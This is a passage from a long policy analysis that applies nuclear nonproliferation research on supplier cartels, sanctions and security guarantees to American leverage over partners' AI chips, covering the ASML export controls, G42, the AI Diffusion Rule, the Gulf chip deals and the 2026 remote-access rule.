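The Soviet Union had almost no influence in Pretoria, so it passed the problem to the governments that did. One bloc leader can help another in this way, because a patron may miss or prefer to ignore what its own partners are doing. But the pressure stopped only the test, and South Africa went on to build six bombs. Bidgood and Potter stress that the superpowers cooperated despite fierce competition in the Horn of Africa and stalled arms control talks. However, the superpowers were dealing with a state that neither wanted to defend in public,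 which made the case easier than most.

### Gheorghe's theory of the nuclear market

Governments that want a nuclear bomb usually have to buy part of what they need. Gheorghe bases her theory on this need and divides states into three roles. Buyers want the technology to build a bomb or to keep the option to build one later. Suppliers want market share, and the great powers act as "thwarters", which try to prevent dangerous sales.

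When many suppliers compete, each knows that the buyer has alternatives, even if nobody mentions them, so it offers lower prices, better equipment and looser conditions. A supplier that insists on strict inspections may lose the contract. Gheorghe uses a standard formula to show how quickly a buyer's options grow. A buyer with n suppliers can set r of them against each other in n!/(r!(n − r)!) ways. With ten suppliers and four bidders at a time, that is 210 combinations. Few buyers ever had ten sellers willing to supply a reprocessing plant, so the figure exaggerates the choice they had.

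India did this very well in the 1950s. Its nuclear chief, Homi Bhabha, signed an agreement with France in 1951 to work towards a research reactor, and let the British know enough about it to worry them. Britain then supplied a better design and gave India more control. In July 1955, while the Americans were arranging to supply another reactor, Bhabha accepted an invitation to Moscow, and the Indians would not say whether they had made a deal there. Both superpowers wanted to sell to India, partly because each feared that the other would do too little to prevent an Indian bomb. American companies built India's first nuclear power stations and helped with the reprocessing plant that gave it plutonium in 1964.

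Great powers can stop this kind of bidding by organising the suppliers into a cartel. Members agree not to sell enrichment or reprocessing plants to countries without them, and to require inspections with other sales. Ideally, these inspections are part of "full-scope" safeguards, which cover all of a buyer's nuclear facilities, not only the imported ones. If every member follows the same rules, the buyer has no other supplier to turn to. Gheorghe thinks a cartel works better than sanctions, military strikes or threats to abandon an ally, because an ally that can still buy the technology can survive all of these.

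Whether the great powers can form an effective cartel depends on how many of them there are and how intense their rivalry is. If there are several, each can leave the burden to the others, and they find it harder to agree on punishing a rule-breaker. With only two, each leads a fairly stable camp and can press the suppliers inside it. But rivals who badly want to hurt each other may undermine each other's restrictions or refuse to coordinate at all. Gheorghe combines these two conditions into five predictions and assigns the years since 1945 to three of them.

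| Great powers | Rivalry | Control of the market | Spread of the bomb | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several | Intense | Very weak | Sharp rise | Her forecast if rivalry keeps growing |
| Two | Intense | Weak | Steep growth | 1945–1974 |
| Several | Mild | Limited | Moderate rise | None |
| Two | Mild | Strong | Slowdown | 1975–1990 |
| One | None | Very strong | Levelling off | 1991–2014 |

Two hostile blocs meet only the first condition. Gheorghe ranks them above several hostile powers but below several powers on fairly good terms, so having two AI blocs would not by itself be enough. Snyder's argument about bipolar alliances concerns a patron's leverage over its own allies. Under Gheorghe's theory, that leverage is much weaker if the other bloc is willing to supply what the patron withholds.

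### How well the theory fits

Gheorghe tests the theory with data on the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants. Sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology fell sharply after 1975. Of the ten states that have built nuclear weapons, seven did so by 1974, two between 1975 and 1990, and one, North Korea, after that. In her newer book, *Market of Doom*, she sorts the cases the same way. China, India and Israel exploited the open market of the early Cold War, while latecomers such as Brazil and Iraq faced suppliers who had begun to coordinate.

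The count of nuclear states is weaker evidence for her theory than it seems, because the early seven include the United States and the Soviet Union, the two states that were supposed to thwart the others. Without them, a new nuclear state appeared about every six years before 1975 and about every eight years from then until 1990. The drop in sales is better evidence, and so is the fact that no state that first sought the bomb after 1975 had one by 1990.

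Some of the cases don't fit Gheorghe's argument well. China got its enrichment plant from a single supplier, its patron, which wanted political support in return, and not by playing sellers off against each other. Gheorghe treats North Korea as an exception that relied on Pakistani enrichment technology, but its first bombs used plutonium from a reactor it had built at home. She also credits the NSG with stopping South Korea, but Seoul dropped the French plant in the same month that the group adopted its guidelines. American, Canadian and French pressure within one bloc explains that outcome well enough without the Soviet Union.

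The dates raise another problem. The superpowers negotiated the NPT during what Gheorghe calls the period of intense rivalry. During the mild period, the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan and the two sides had some of their worst confrontations over nuclear missiles in Europe. The NSG held no full meetings between 1978 and 1991, though its members kept following its guidelines. Hostile powers can evidently agree on rules against a shared danger and follow them while competing elsewhere.

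Early (2020), in *Article Review 136*, offers two other explanations for the slowdown. One is that the NPT, the exporters' groups, nuclear-weapon-free zones and later a United Nations resolution on export controls made it steadily harder to get a bomb, whatever the distribution of power. The other is that nuclear suppliers learned which technologies were dangerous to share. They didn't fully understand this in the 1950s, but they did after India's test. If Early is right about learning, suppliers will not return to the habits of the 1950s just because there are more great powers.

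These explanations overlap with Gheorghe's, since the superpowers wrote many of the rules and learned some of the lessons together. They differ most in their predictions. Early points out that Gheorghe's data include no multipolar period, so her predictions for one are untested. Early suggests waiting ten to twenty years to see whether sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology rise sharply.

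Gheorghe wrote in 2019 that the cartel was already weakening. China was selling reactors to Pakistan, which had not signed the NPT, and the great powers could not agree on whether to admit India or Pakistan to the NSG. Saudi Arabia was collecting rival bids for power stations and also wanted enrichment. The Arms Control Association's *In 2026, a Growing Risk of Nuclear Proliferation* warns that the whole system is in danger of collapse, as more governments debate the value of a bomb and the technical barriers fall. Petrovics's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) also blames great-power competition for eroding the system, but argues that the United States, China and Russia still share an interest in restoring it.

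More talk about nuclear weapons supports Gheorghe's theory only indirectly, because the theory is about nuclear sales. Washington's recent backing for enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea is closer to what she predicted. The United States did more than any other country to organise the cartel, and it is now prepared to relax the cartel's central rule for an ally.

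## Why pressure worked on some allies and not on others

In the 1970s South Korea and Pakistan both tried to buy a reprocessing plant from France, and both sales fell through after Washington objected. South Korea then suspended its weapons program, while Pakistan went on to build the bomb, so control over exports can't fully explain the difference. The two countries differed in how much they depended on the United States and how much the United States needed them.

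The table compares the main cases. How much an ally depended on its patron, and how much the patron needed the ally, are partly matters of judgement.

| Ally (patron) | Dependence on the patron | Stage when the patron found out | Main levers | Did the patron need the ally? | Result and relapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea (US) | High: troops, reactors, loans | Early, 1974: no plant, no plutonium | Reactor loan, fuel rights, pressure on suppliers, warnings about the alliance | Not urgently | Gave up the plant and suspended the program in 1976; missile work resumed in 1977; small secret experiments later |
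| Taiwan (US) | Very high: arms, reactor fuel, a treaty until 1980 | 1970s: a reactor but no reprocessing plant. 1988: advanced design, unfinished plant | Nuclear exports, inspections, removal of the fuel | Little, as Washington courted China | Stopped in 1977, restarted in the 1980s, stopped for good in 1988 |
| West Germany (US) | High for defence, low for technology | No known national program | Persuasion, consultation, some talk of troop cuts | Yes, in NATO | Signed the NPT in 1969; kept enrichment and reprocessing |
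| France (US) | Low: own uranium and industry | Well advanced by the late 1950s | Refusal of help and of some exports | Yes, in NATO | Built the bomb; later received American help |
| Israel (US) | Moderate: political support, later aircraft | Reactor under construction, 1960 | Visits, a threat to the relationship | Less than it needed votes at home | Built the bomb but never declared it |
| Pakistan (US) | Low in 1979, high from 1981 | Enrichment under way, 1978–79 | Aid cutoffs, private warnings | Yes, during the Afghan war | Built the bomb; tested in 1998 |
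| China (USSR) | High for technology until 1960 | The patron helped from the start | Withdrawal of all help | Yes in 1957, less later | Tested in 1964 |
| Romania (USSR) | Falling, as Western sellers appeared | Plans to buy plants, 1967 | Strict terms on reactor sales | Somewhat | Secretly separated a little plutonium in 1985 |
| North Korea (USSR) | High until about 1990 | Reactor under construction, 1985 | Power stations in return for joining the NPT | Less by 1990 | Joined in 1985, left in 2003, tested in 2006 |

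South Korea and Taiwan, the two American partners that ended their weapons programs under pressure, were among the most dependent on Washington. But dependence alone was not enough. Washington could have cut off Pakistan's aid in the 1980s or withheld Israel's Phantom jets in 1969, yet both countries had good reason to think it would not.

Early discovery helps, but whether the ally has already produced bomb material seems to matter most. American officials could still stop Taiwan in 1988 because it had not yet separated any plutonium for a weapon, but the 1990 aid cutoff came too late to stop Pakistan.

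Nine cases are too few to separate these causes, which also tend to occur together. For instance, a dependent ally usually has to buy its nuclear technology abroad, so its patron is more likely to discover the program early. The table also leaves out nearly all the states that could have started a program but never did.

### The programs that never started

*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014) focuses on those missing states. It combines a statistical analysis of countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000 with a new dataset of American sanctions against nuclear programs, and examines South Korea and Taiwan in detail. It finds that since the late 1970s sanctions have failed to stop programs already under way but have deterred other states from starting one.

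Miller explains this pattern by a selection effect, in which the states easiest to deter never start a program and so nobody counts them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that twenty states want the bomb. Twelve depend heavily on the United States, expect punishment and never start. The other eight depend on it very little, so they start programs and continue despite sanctions. An observer who looks only at the sanctions Washington imposed will find eight failures and no successes, although the threat of sanctions stopped twelve states.

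The actual record of imposed sanctions is nearly as poor. According to Miller's later book, *Stopping the Bomb*, in three of 22 cases (about 14 percent) they ended a program that had already started. The figure appears in Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019), *Roundtable XI-9*, which collects reviews of the book and Miller's reply. One reviewer, Matthew Fuhrmann, compares sanctions with speeding fines, which have to be judged by the drivers who keep to the limit as well as by the number of tickets.

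The threat deters only if it is believable and the state is vulnerable. Miller measures vulnerability by a country's trade with the United States, the economic and military aid it receives and the American troops on its territory. He argues that the threat became credible in the late 1970s, when Congress had passed laws penalising nuclear programs and Washington began to impose sanctions regularly. Dependence should therefore have discouraged new programs mainly after then. The broad pattern fits this prediction. Nearly a dozen countries started weapons programs between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple in the following decades, according to Brown University's profile of Miller. Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started theirs between 1970 and 1976. Miller says that no country firmly aligned with the United States has started a weapons program since the late 1970s.

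The theory also allows that pressure can sometimes stop an existing program. South Korea and Taiwan began theirs before the laws existed, so they could easily have underestimated the punishment. Iraq, and for a time Iran, faced sanctions from many countries at once, which probably cost them more than they had expected. Miller's earlier thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, likewise finds that a credible threat can stop a program when the state is dependent and has misjudged the risk of sanctions.

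The NPT also came into force in 1970, and the main nuclear exporters began to coordinate in 1975. Fuhrmann suspects that Miller's comparison of the years before and after 1976 may partly reflect the treaty's effect. Miller replies that joining the NPT and depending on the United States each reduced the odds that a country would seek the bomb when he included both in his model. He also doubts that export controls could explain why America's partners in particular stopped starting weapons programs, since the Soviet Union and the main European exporters applied the controls too. This is a fairly good answer, although America's partners were also the states most likely to have American protection, which might also explain their restraint.

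There is less evidence about what governments were thinking. Another reviewer, Julia Macdonald, notes that Miller often judges a threat's credibility by whether the state complied. But a government might believe a threat and still carry on, for example because it thinks it can hide the program. Miller accepts that more documents from the governments under pressure would have improved the book. The laws themselves were public, but Lanoszka adds that Washington dealt with South Korea and Taiwan quietly, so it isn't clear how many other governments learned from their treatment.

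Taiwan's second effort is harder for Miller to explain. It came in the 1980s, when the laws were in force and Washington had already made Taiwan stop once, so Taiwan had good reason to expect punishment. Macdonald suggests that its leaders may have expected the United States to abandon them whatever they did, or not to notice what they were doing. Both are plausible, because Taiwan had just lost its defence treaty and had become good at disguising bomb research.

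### Whether guarantees prevent bomb programs

Sanctions are one possible reason why allies never started nuclear weapons programs. Another is that they felt safe. Bleek and Lorber (2013), in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, combine a statistical analysis of many countries with a case study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. They conclude that security guarantees significantly reduce a state's inclination to seek nuclear weapons.

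Over half of the states that considered nuclear weapons were aligned with the United States, but this raw count makes security guarantees look less useful than they are. Patrons tend to protect states that are in danger, and those states have more reason than most to want a bomb. South Korea might well have wanted one even more without its defense treaty with the United States. Counting only the sanctions that were imposed similarly makes sanctions look less useful than they are.

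The statistical studies still disagree. Lanoszka cites one that found that an alliance with a major power made a state less likely to acquire or even consider the bomb. Another found that states with and without a nuclear protector were about equally likely to have a weapons program, though protectors discouraged the states they protected from taking their programs further. A robustness test of such findings found only a weak link between alliances and the spread of nuclear weapons.

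Part of the trouble is measuring which states sought nuclear weapons. In their introduction to the journal issue that included Bleek and Lorber's article, Gartzke and Kroenig describe the usual method, which is to record whether each state explored, pursued, acquired or possessed them. Lanoszka objects that the datasets often rely on what leaders said later. They can include Indonesia because its leaders talked about a bomb, yet miss Japan, Italy and West Germany, which sought enrichment and reprocessing while deflecting foreign scrutiny. All three were American allies, so leaving them out would make guarantees look more effective than they were.

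The form of the guarantee also matters. In *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation*, the political scientist Dan Reiter compares several kinds of commitment, including alliances and nuclear weapons stationed abroad. He argues that a commitment can weaken a threatened state's motive for building a bomb by reducing its fear of abandonment. He also says that the state may reject some kinds, such as foreign nuclear weapons on its soil, because they increase its risk of being drawn into its protector's wars.

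An LSE (2014) article on deterrence reports that public alliance commitments have prevented attacks more effectively than stationing nuclear weapons abroad, and concludes that words are "as good as deeds". The finding is about deterring enemies, who may judge a guarantee differently from the ally that relies on it. It also compares promises with nuclear deployments, not troops, so it is compatible with Lanoszka's argument that allies want soldiers.

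### Lanoszka's case for prevention

Lanoszka argues that a patron can deter an ally from starting a bomb program much more easily than it can stop one already under way. In this account, the best deterrent is a stable force of conventional troops. The troops reassure the ally and also make it easier to restrain, because the two armies plan together and the patron can see some of the ally's preparations.

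Lanoszka compares West Germany with Japan, two rich democracies that hosted large American forces. Eisenhower's wish to rely on fewer soldiers had alarmed Adenauer, but it worried Japan much less because of Japan's geography. Japan became uneasy only after China's 1964 nuclear test. As the American war in Vietnam went badly, it turned to hedging and made uranium centrifuges a national priority. But China was Japan's enemy, so the case also fits the simpler theory that states seek the bomb when their enemies become more dangerous.

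Australia is a better example of a promise without troops. Its government was alarmed that no military power backed the American commitment, and tried to get nuclear weapons. Australia gave up the project when the Labor Party came to power. This supports another of Lanoszka's claims, that allies often stop for reasons that have little to do with their patron.

Lanoszka gives two main reasons why reversing a program is difficult. First, a government that starts one has usually already accepted the risk of punishment. Second, the patron has to repair the ally's confidence, often while the problem that led the patron to damage it remains. If the patron wanted to withdraw troops to save money, it probably still wants to save money, so the ally will find a new promise to keep them there hard to believe.

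The patron's best remaining source of pressure is the ally's economic and technological dependence, especially if the patron targets the nuclear program itself by blocking the loans, equipment and materials that nuclear power requires. Washington used the Kori II reactor loan this way against South Korea. The political scientist Robert Pape doubts that economic sanctions achieve much, because nationalism makes societies willing to endure hardship and governments find ways around the sanctions. But Daniel Drezner, another sanctions scholar, finds that states win more concessions when they sanction allies than adversaries, though they sanction allies less often. Lanoszka concludes that sanctions are the best tool patrons have, although the whole set is weak.

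Lanoszka and Miller both think that prevention is easier than reversal and that economic dependence matters, but they disagree about how much credit American threats deserve for the programs that never started. Miller's statistics cannot fully settle this, because his measure of dependence includes American troops, which Lanoszka regards as reassurance. A country with many American soldiers may forgo the bomb because it fears losing them or because it feels safe. The timing somewhat favours Miller, since the troops were there long before the laws of the 1970s. Dalton (2026) also gives American efforts much of the credit, calling them "remarkably effective" and noting that Italy and Sweden eventually shelved their nuclear ambitions too.

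### When an ally stops

A simple condition can bring these arguments together. An ally that has a bomb program weighs what the program is worth against what it would lose by continuing and gain by stopping. It stops when:

**chance of success × value of the bomb < expected penalty + reward for stopping**

The expected penalty is the chance that the patron detects the program, times the chance that it carries out its threat (the threat's credibility), times the loss to the ally. The value of the bomb is how much better off the ally would be with it. That value is high for an ally that faces a dangerous enemy and doubts that its patron would defend it. Governments don't calculate this neatly, and the numbers that follow are invented.

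Suppose an ally has a 0.5 chance of building a bomb it values at 100, so the program is worth 50. Its patron threatens to cut off civilian nuclear technology, a loss the ally values at 60. If the chance of detection is 0.8 and the threat's credibility is 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.8 × 0.7 × 60 = 33.6, which is less than 50, so the ally continues. If the patron also offers a reward worth 20 for stopping, such as help with a reactor, the ally's expected loss from continuing rises to 53.6, so it stops.

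In the same example, prevention is easier partly because an ally that hasn't started the program still has to consider the cost of building the bomb. If that cost is 20, the program is worth only 30, and the penalty of 33.6 is enough to deter the ally. Once the ally has spent the money, the program is worth 50 again and the same threat fails. A believable guarantee reduces the value of the bomb to the ally. If American troops make the ally feel safe enough to value the bomb at 60 instead of 100, the program is worth 30 even after the money is spent, and the ally stops.

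A patron can also reduce the ally's chance of success. If the patron persuades foreign suppliers to withdraw and the chance falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the program is worth 30 and the ally stops without any reward. Something like this happened to South Korea when France and Canada turned against its plans, and Gheorghe expects a suppliers' cartel to work this way. In Taiwan, closing the reactor and removing its fuel reduced the chance of success almost to zero.

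Threats lose credibility when an ally knows that its patron needs it for a war, as Pakistan did in the 1980s. Such an ally might put the chance of punishment at 0.2, which lowers the expected penalty to 9.6. A reward also has no effect on the decision if the ally expects to receive it whether or not it stops. In the roundtable by Saunders and colleagues, Andrew Coe argues that American inducements failed with France and Pakistan for this reason. Miller agrees that rewards can help, and thinks a more valuable offer, such as a stronger formal alliance, might have worked on Pakistan.

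Penalties also have to be conditional, as Miller argued in CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019). If the ally in the example sees a 0.5 chance of losing the technology even if it stops, it expects to lose 30 anyway, and stopping saves it only 3.6. Miller thinks Washington has taught some of its adversaries to expect this. Iraq dismantled its weapons programs after the 1991 Gulf War but remained under sanctions, and the United States invaded it in 2003. Libya gave up its program in 2003, and in 2011 Washington backed the air campaign that overthrew Libya's leader. In 2018 the United States withdrew from its nuclear agreement with Iran while Iran was complying. None of these states was an ally, but an ally could draw the same lesson.

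### Threatening to leave

The condition also clarifies Lanoszka's objection to Gerzhoy's theory. Suppose the patron offers no reward and instead adds a threat to withdraw its protection. The ally would lose 80 if the patron withdrew, but the threat's credibility is only 0.3. Lanoszka gives reasons to expect low credibility. Ending an American treaty involves Congress and several government agencies, other allies would start to worry, and an enemy might see a chance to attack. The threat adds 0.8 × 0.3 × 80 = 19.2 to the penalty, raising it to 52.8. This is more than 50, so the ally should stop.

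But the threat may also convince the ally that its patron is unreliable, and an ally that expects to face its enemy alone has more use for a bomb. If the bomb's value rises to 130, the program is worth 65 and the ally continues. This is Lanoszka's paradox, that fear of abandonment can hardly both start a bomb program and end it. The threat still helps the patron here, because it adds 19.2 to the penalty and only 15 to the program's worth. It would leave the patron worse off than making no threat only if the bomb's value rose above 138.4.

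Gerzhoy could reply that a conditional threat should raise the bomb's value less. The patron leaves only if it detects the program and carries out the threat, and the chance of both is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. If the bomb is worth 130 to the ally when the patron leaves and 100 otherwise, its average value is 107.2 and the program is worth 53.6. That is barely above the penalty of 52.8, so a small reward would persuade the ally to stop.

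His theory also includes a promise of continued protection. Restoring that reward of 20 raises the total to 72.8, which outweighs the program even if the bomb is worth 130. Lanoszka would probably answer that an ally has less reason to believe such a promise from a patron that has just threatened to leave. If the ally values the promise at less than 12.2, it continues the program. The disagreement is therefore about whether the ally expects to keep its protection after it complies.

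South Korea's experience gives some support to Gerzhoy's argument. Park suspended his program after the Ford administration combined warnings with reassurance. South Korea resumed missile work under Carter, whose plan to withdraw troops did not depend on what South Korea did. An ally probably reacts worse to a patron that plans to leave regardless than to one that will stay if the ally meets its terms.

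Korda (2018), in *The only choice is both choices*, draws a similar conclusion from South Korea and West Germany. If a patron relies only on reassurance or only on threats, its ally is likely to hedge by secretly building up its nuclear capabilities while staying under the patron's protection. Korda recommends combining the two. Reassurance alone leaves the ally with little to lose by continuing in secret, and threats alone give it a stronger motive to continue. Taiwan in the 1980s is a good example of the problem with threats alone, since it still faced American pressure but no longer had a defence treaty.

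### Weaker levers

The United States may now be less able to pressure its allies. Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023) argue in *The End of Inhibition* that American efforts against the spread of nuclear weapons relied on material power, agreement between its political parties and a reputation for legitimate leadership, and that all three are weakening. By one common index of national power, the American share of the world total was consistently above 20 percent in the 1960s, when Washington was pressing West Germany. In 2016 it was 13 percent, and China's was 23 percent.

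Deeper political divisions make American promises less reliable, because the next president may not keep them. China's rise also gives some states another great power to turn to, which would reduce the harm from American sanctions. Iran, for example, kept selling oil to China despite the sanctions Washington reimposed in 2018. An American ally that fears China, as Taiwan does, would find it harder to turn to Beijing. Both changes mean that Washington has to offer larger rewards for restraint. Anderson and colleagues interpret Washington's 2023 promise of closer nuclear consultation with South Korea as a case of having to "pay more".

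The form of leverage that Lanoszka considers most useful has weakened too. The United States supplied only four of the 33 foreign-built power reactors whose construction began between 2000 and 2023, while China and Russia together supplied 19. When Washington negotiated a nuclear agreement with Vietnam in 2014, it had to settle for a non-binding statement that Vietnam did not intend to enrich uranium. Japan and Russia were willing to sell Vietnam reactors with fewer conditions.

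## American leverage over partners' chips and AI since 2018

The United States has lost much of its control over nuclear exports, but it still has strong control over the hardware that AI runs on. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the advanced chips. According to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, in May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance (how much computing large groups of AI chips can do together), and China had 15 percent.

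Washington has used this position to get partners to stop selling equipment to China, drop Chinese suppliers and accept conditions on American chips. The partners have mostly complied, after bargaining. But Washington was trying to deny technology to China and win markets for American companies. It is not known to have asked a partner to slow its own AI development in any of these cases.

### ASML's machines

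The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. In 2018 a Chinese chipmaker ordered one, and the Dutch government granted an export licence. The Trump administration wanted to stop the delivery, but American export rules covered a foreign machine bound for China only if American parts made up more than a quarter of its value. According to a January 2020 Reuters investigation, a Commerce Department audit found that the machine fell below that threshold.

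So American officials lobbied the Dutch instead. When Prime Minister Mark Rutte visited the White House in July 2019, they gave him an intelligence report on what China might do with the technology. The licence had just expired, and the Dutch government did not renew it.

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of American chipmaking equipment to China and wanted the Netherlands and Japan to do the same. Otherwise the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron could have taken some of the business that American toolmakers were giving up. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but did not publish it. In March the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, told parliament that ASML would need licences for its most advanced deep ultraviolet machines, the generation below extreme ultraviolet (EUV). Japan announced controls on 23 kinds of equipment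 the same month. Neither government named China as the target.

Washington could apply stronger pressure than lobbying, because it could extend its own export rules to foreign products that depend on American technology. In October 2023 it applied them to some older ASML machines bound for advanced Chinese factories. The Dutch government put the same machines under its own licensing in September 2024, so that ASML would apply to The Hague instead of Washington. When the United States extended its rules to much more foreign equipment in December 2024, it exempted countries with comparable controls, including the Netherlands and Japan. Both governments kept authority over their own exporters by adopting much of what Washington wanted.

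The partners also kept much of their trade with China. ASML could still sell less advanced machines there, and Chinese companies stocked up. ASML's annual reports show China's share of its sales rising from about 14 percent in 2022 to about 36 percent in 2024. Part of the increase came from a backlog of older orders, but it still shows how much business the controls allowed.

The Netherlands and Japan were suppliers to a third country whose program Washington feared, as France was in 1975 when Washington wanted it to cancel the sale of a reprocessing plant to South Korea. The episode is therefore good evidence that the United States can organise a suppliers' cartel of the kind Gheorghe describes, but much weaker evidence that it could make the Dutch or the Japanese give up an AI project of their own.

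### G42 drops its Chinese suppliers

G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, wanted American technology. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). G42 had bought equipment from the Chinese company Huawei and invested in Chinese firms, and American officials worried that it would pass advanced technology to China. From 2023 Nvidia needed an American licence to sell its best chips to the UAE, so G42 could not expand much without Washington's consent.

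In December 2023 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the *Financial Times* that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. The next month Mike Gallagher, the chairman of a House committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to consider restricting exports to G42. The administration could then point to a threat from Congress, much as Ambassador Sneider had in Seoul. In February 2024 G42's investment fund said it had sold its Chinese holdings.

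G42's reward came in April, when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined its board. Microsoft said the two companies had also signed a binding agreement, with assurances to both governments, to develop and use AI securely and responsibly. G42 would run its applications on Microsoft's cloud.

The method resembles the one Korda recommends for nuclear allies, which combines a threat with a valuable reward. It also helped that G42 had no equally good alternative supplier. The chips arrived slowly, however. Microsoft disclosed in November 2025 that the licences it obtained under Biden had let it build up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the UAE, which is modest for a country that wants to be an AI power. Much of the public evidence that G42 dropped its Chinese suppliers comes from G42 itself.

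### Ranking countries for chips

In its last days the Biden administration tried to replace this case-by-case bargaining with a worldwide system. On 13 January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published what became known as the AI Diffusion Rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports. It sorted the world into three groups:

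- Eighteen close allies, including Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, could buy chips with few limits.
- China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none.
- Most other countries, including Israel, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the UAE, would get national quotas of about 50,000 advanced chips each for 2025 to 2027.

A country in the middle group could double its quota by signing an agreement with Washington. Small orders did not count towards the quota. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*, the limit for these orders was 26.9 million units of "total processing performance" per customer per year. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, rates about 15,800 on this scale, so a customer could buy roughly 1,700 of them a year without using the quota.

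Companies that wanted to build more could apply for special status. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarises the bargain as access to the best American models and chips for those willing to accept "certain safety and security mitigations". These precautions included guarded buildings, staff screening, cybersecurity and less reliance on Chinese suppliers, and most were meant to stop theft and smuggling. Under the most widely usable status, a company could also put no more than 7 percent of its AI computing in any one middle-group country.

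The rule would have come closer than any other American measure to limiting partners' own AI development, because its quotas would have made it hard to assemble enough chips in most countries to train a frontier model. But the quotas did not depend on how carefully a country's developers worked, so a cautious Swiss laboratory would have shared the same quota as a careless one.

The rule also gave over a hundred governments the same grievance at once. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top group, and the European Commission objected on the day of publication. Mondaq describes considerable pushback from American allies and AI companies, who argued that the rule would weaken competitiveness and innovation. On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce them. BIS said the rule would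 have reduced dozens of countries to "second-tier status". The same day, it warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could break American export rules.

The quotas never took effect, so nobody knows whether partners would have obeyed them. I suspect Washington would have had trouble keeping them in place even under another president. South Korea resented being treated worse than Japan over a single plant, and under this rule every country could have made such comparisons from a published list.

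### The Gulf deals

President Trump was touring the Gulf when BIS withdrew the rule. In Abu Dhabi he and the Emirati president announced plans for an AI campus that would eventually draw five gigawatts of power. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies operating there.

The Emiratis accepted two main conditions. According to American government statements, the UAE would align its national security rules further with those of the United States, with strong protections against diversion of American technology. It would also finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. Saudi Arabia made similar investment promises. Both Gulf states had some bargaining power because they could offer money and energy. Al Majalla's *Why the race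 to AI dominance has echoes of the Cold War* (2026) notes that they made access to American chips a key part of their talks with Trump.

The announcement still left Washington in control of each delivery. Six months later, in November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. G42's limit was about a third of the yearly number in the preliminary plan. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements. The published conditions covered who could access the chips and how much the buyers would invest in America, but included little about how Emirati or Saudi developers should train or test a powerful model.

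### Renting chips from abroad

Under Washington's controls on China, a Chinese company that could not import an American chip could still rent time on one in another country. In May 2026 guidance, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that they needed licences to supply advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. But a Malaysian-owned data centre in Malaysia could still buy chips and sell Chinese customers access to them.

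A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence for chips they know will go into a data centre, in any country, that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, equal to about 760 H100s. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by spreading a customer's work across several buildings.

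The obligation also applies after the chips are sold. An operator that bought chips for local customers may need a licence if it later wants to rent them to a large Chinese company. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because the chips might be diverted to China. It restores earlier licence requirements for several other groups of countries, which have long included the Gulf states. It also formally repeals most of the January 2025 rule, including the country quotas, though many of the countries that disliked the quotas now need American permission again.

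The five newly listed countries have put up little public resistance. Malaysia told its data centres to comply (CNA, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026), although it has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021 and analysts expect the scrutiny to slow the industry. It had already introduced its own permits for re-exporting American AI chips in July 2025, but Washington evidently did not think they were enough. Singapore's government said it did not condone companies using their association with the country to get round other countries' laws (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, 2026). Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, wants "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*, 2026). Bargaining may come later, since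 BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

The official announcement did not name China. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop anyone from evading existing restrictions by remotely using data centres in third countries, and that the United States wanted the world to adopt American technology for legitimate commercial purposes. The details also favour American companies. Qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt from the new licences that a Malaysian cloud company needs for the five countries, though suppliers must report sales to them.

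Washington has not been consistent about denying chips to China. In January 2026 it dropped its presumption of refusing direct sales there of some advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200, and began considering them case by case. Baker McKenzie lists the conditions, which include independent testing in the United States, proof that American customers have enough supply, and checks on who uses the chips remotely. Partners that gave up Chinese business at Washington's request have reason to notice when it reopens some American sales to China.

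### Who gets the strongest models

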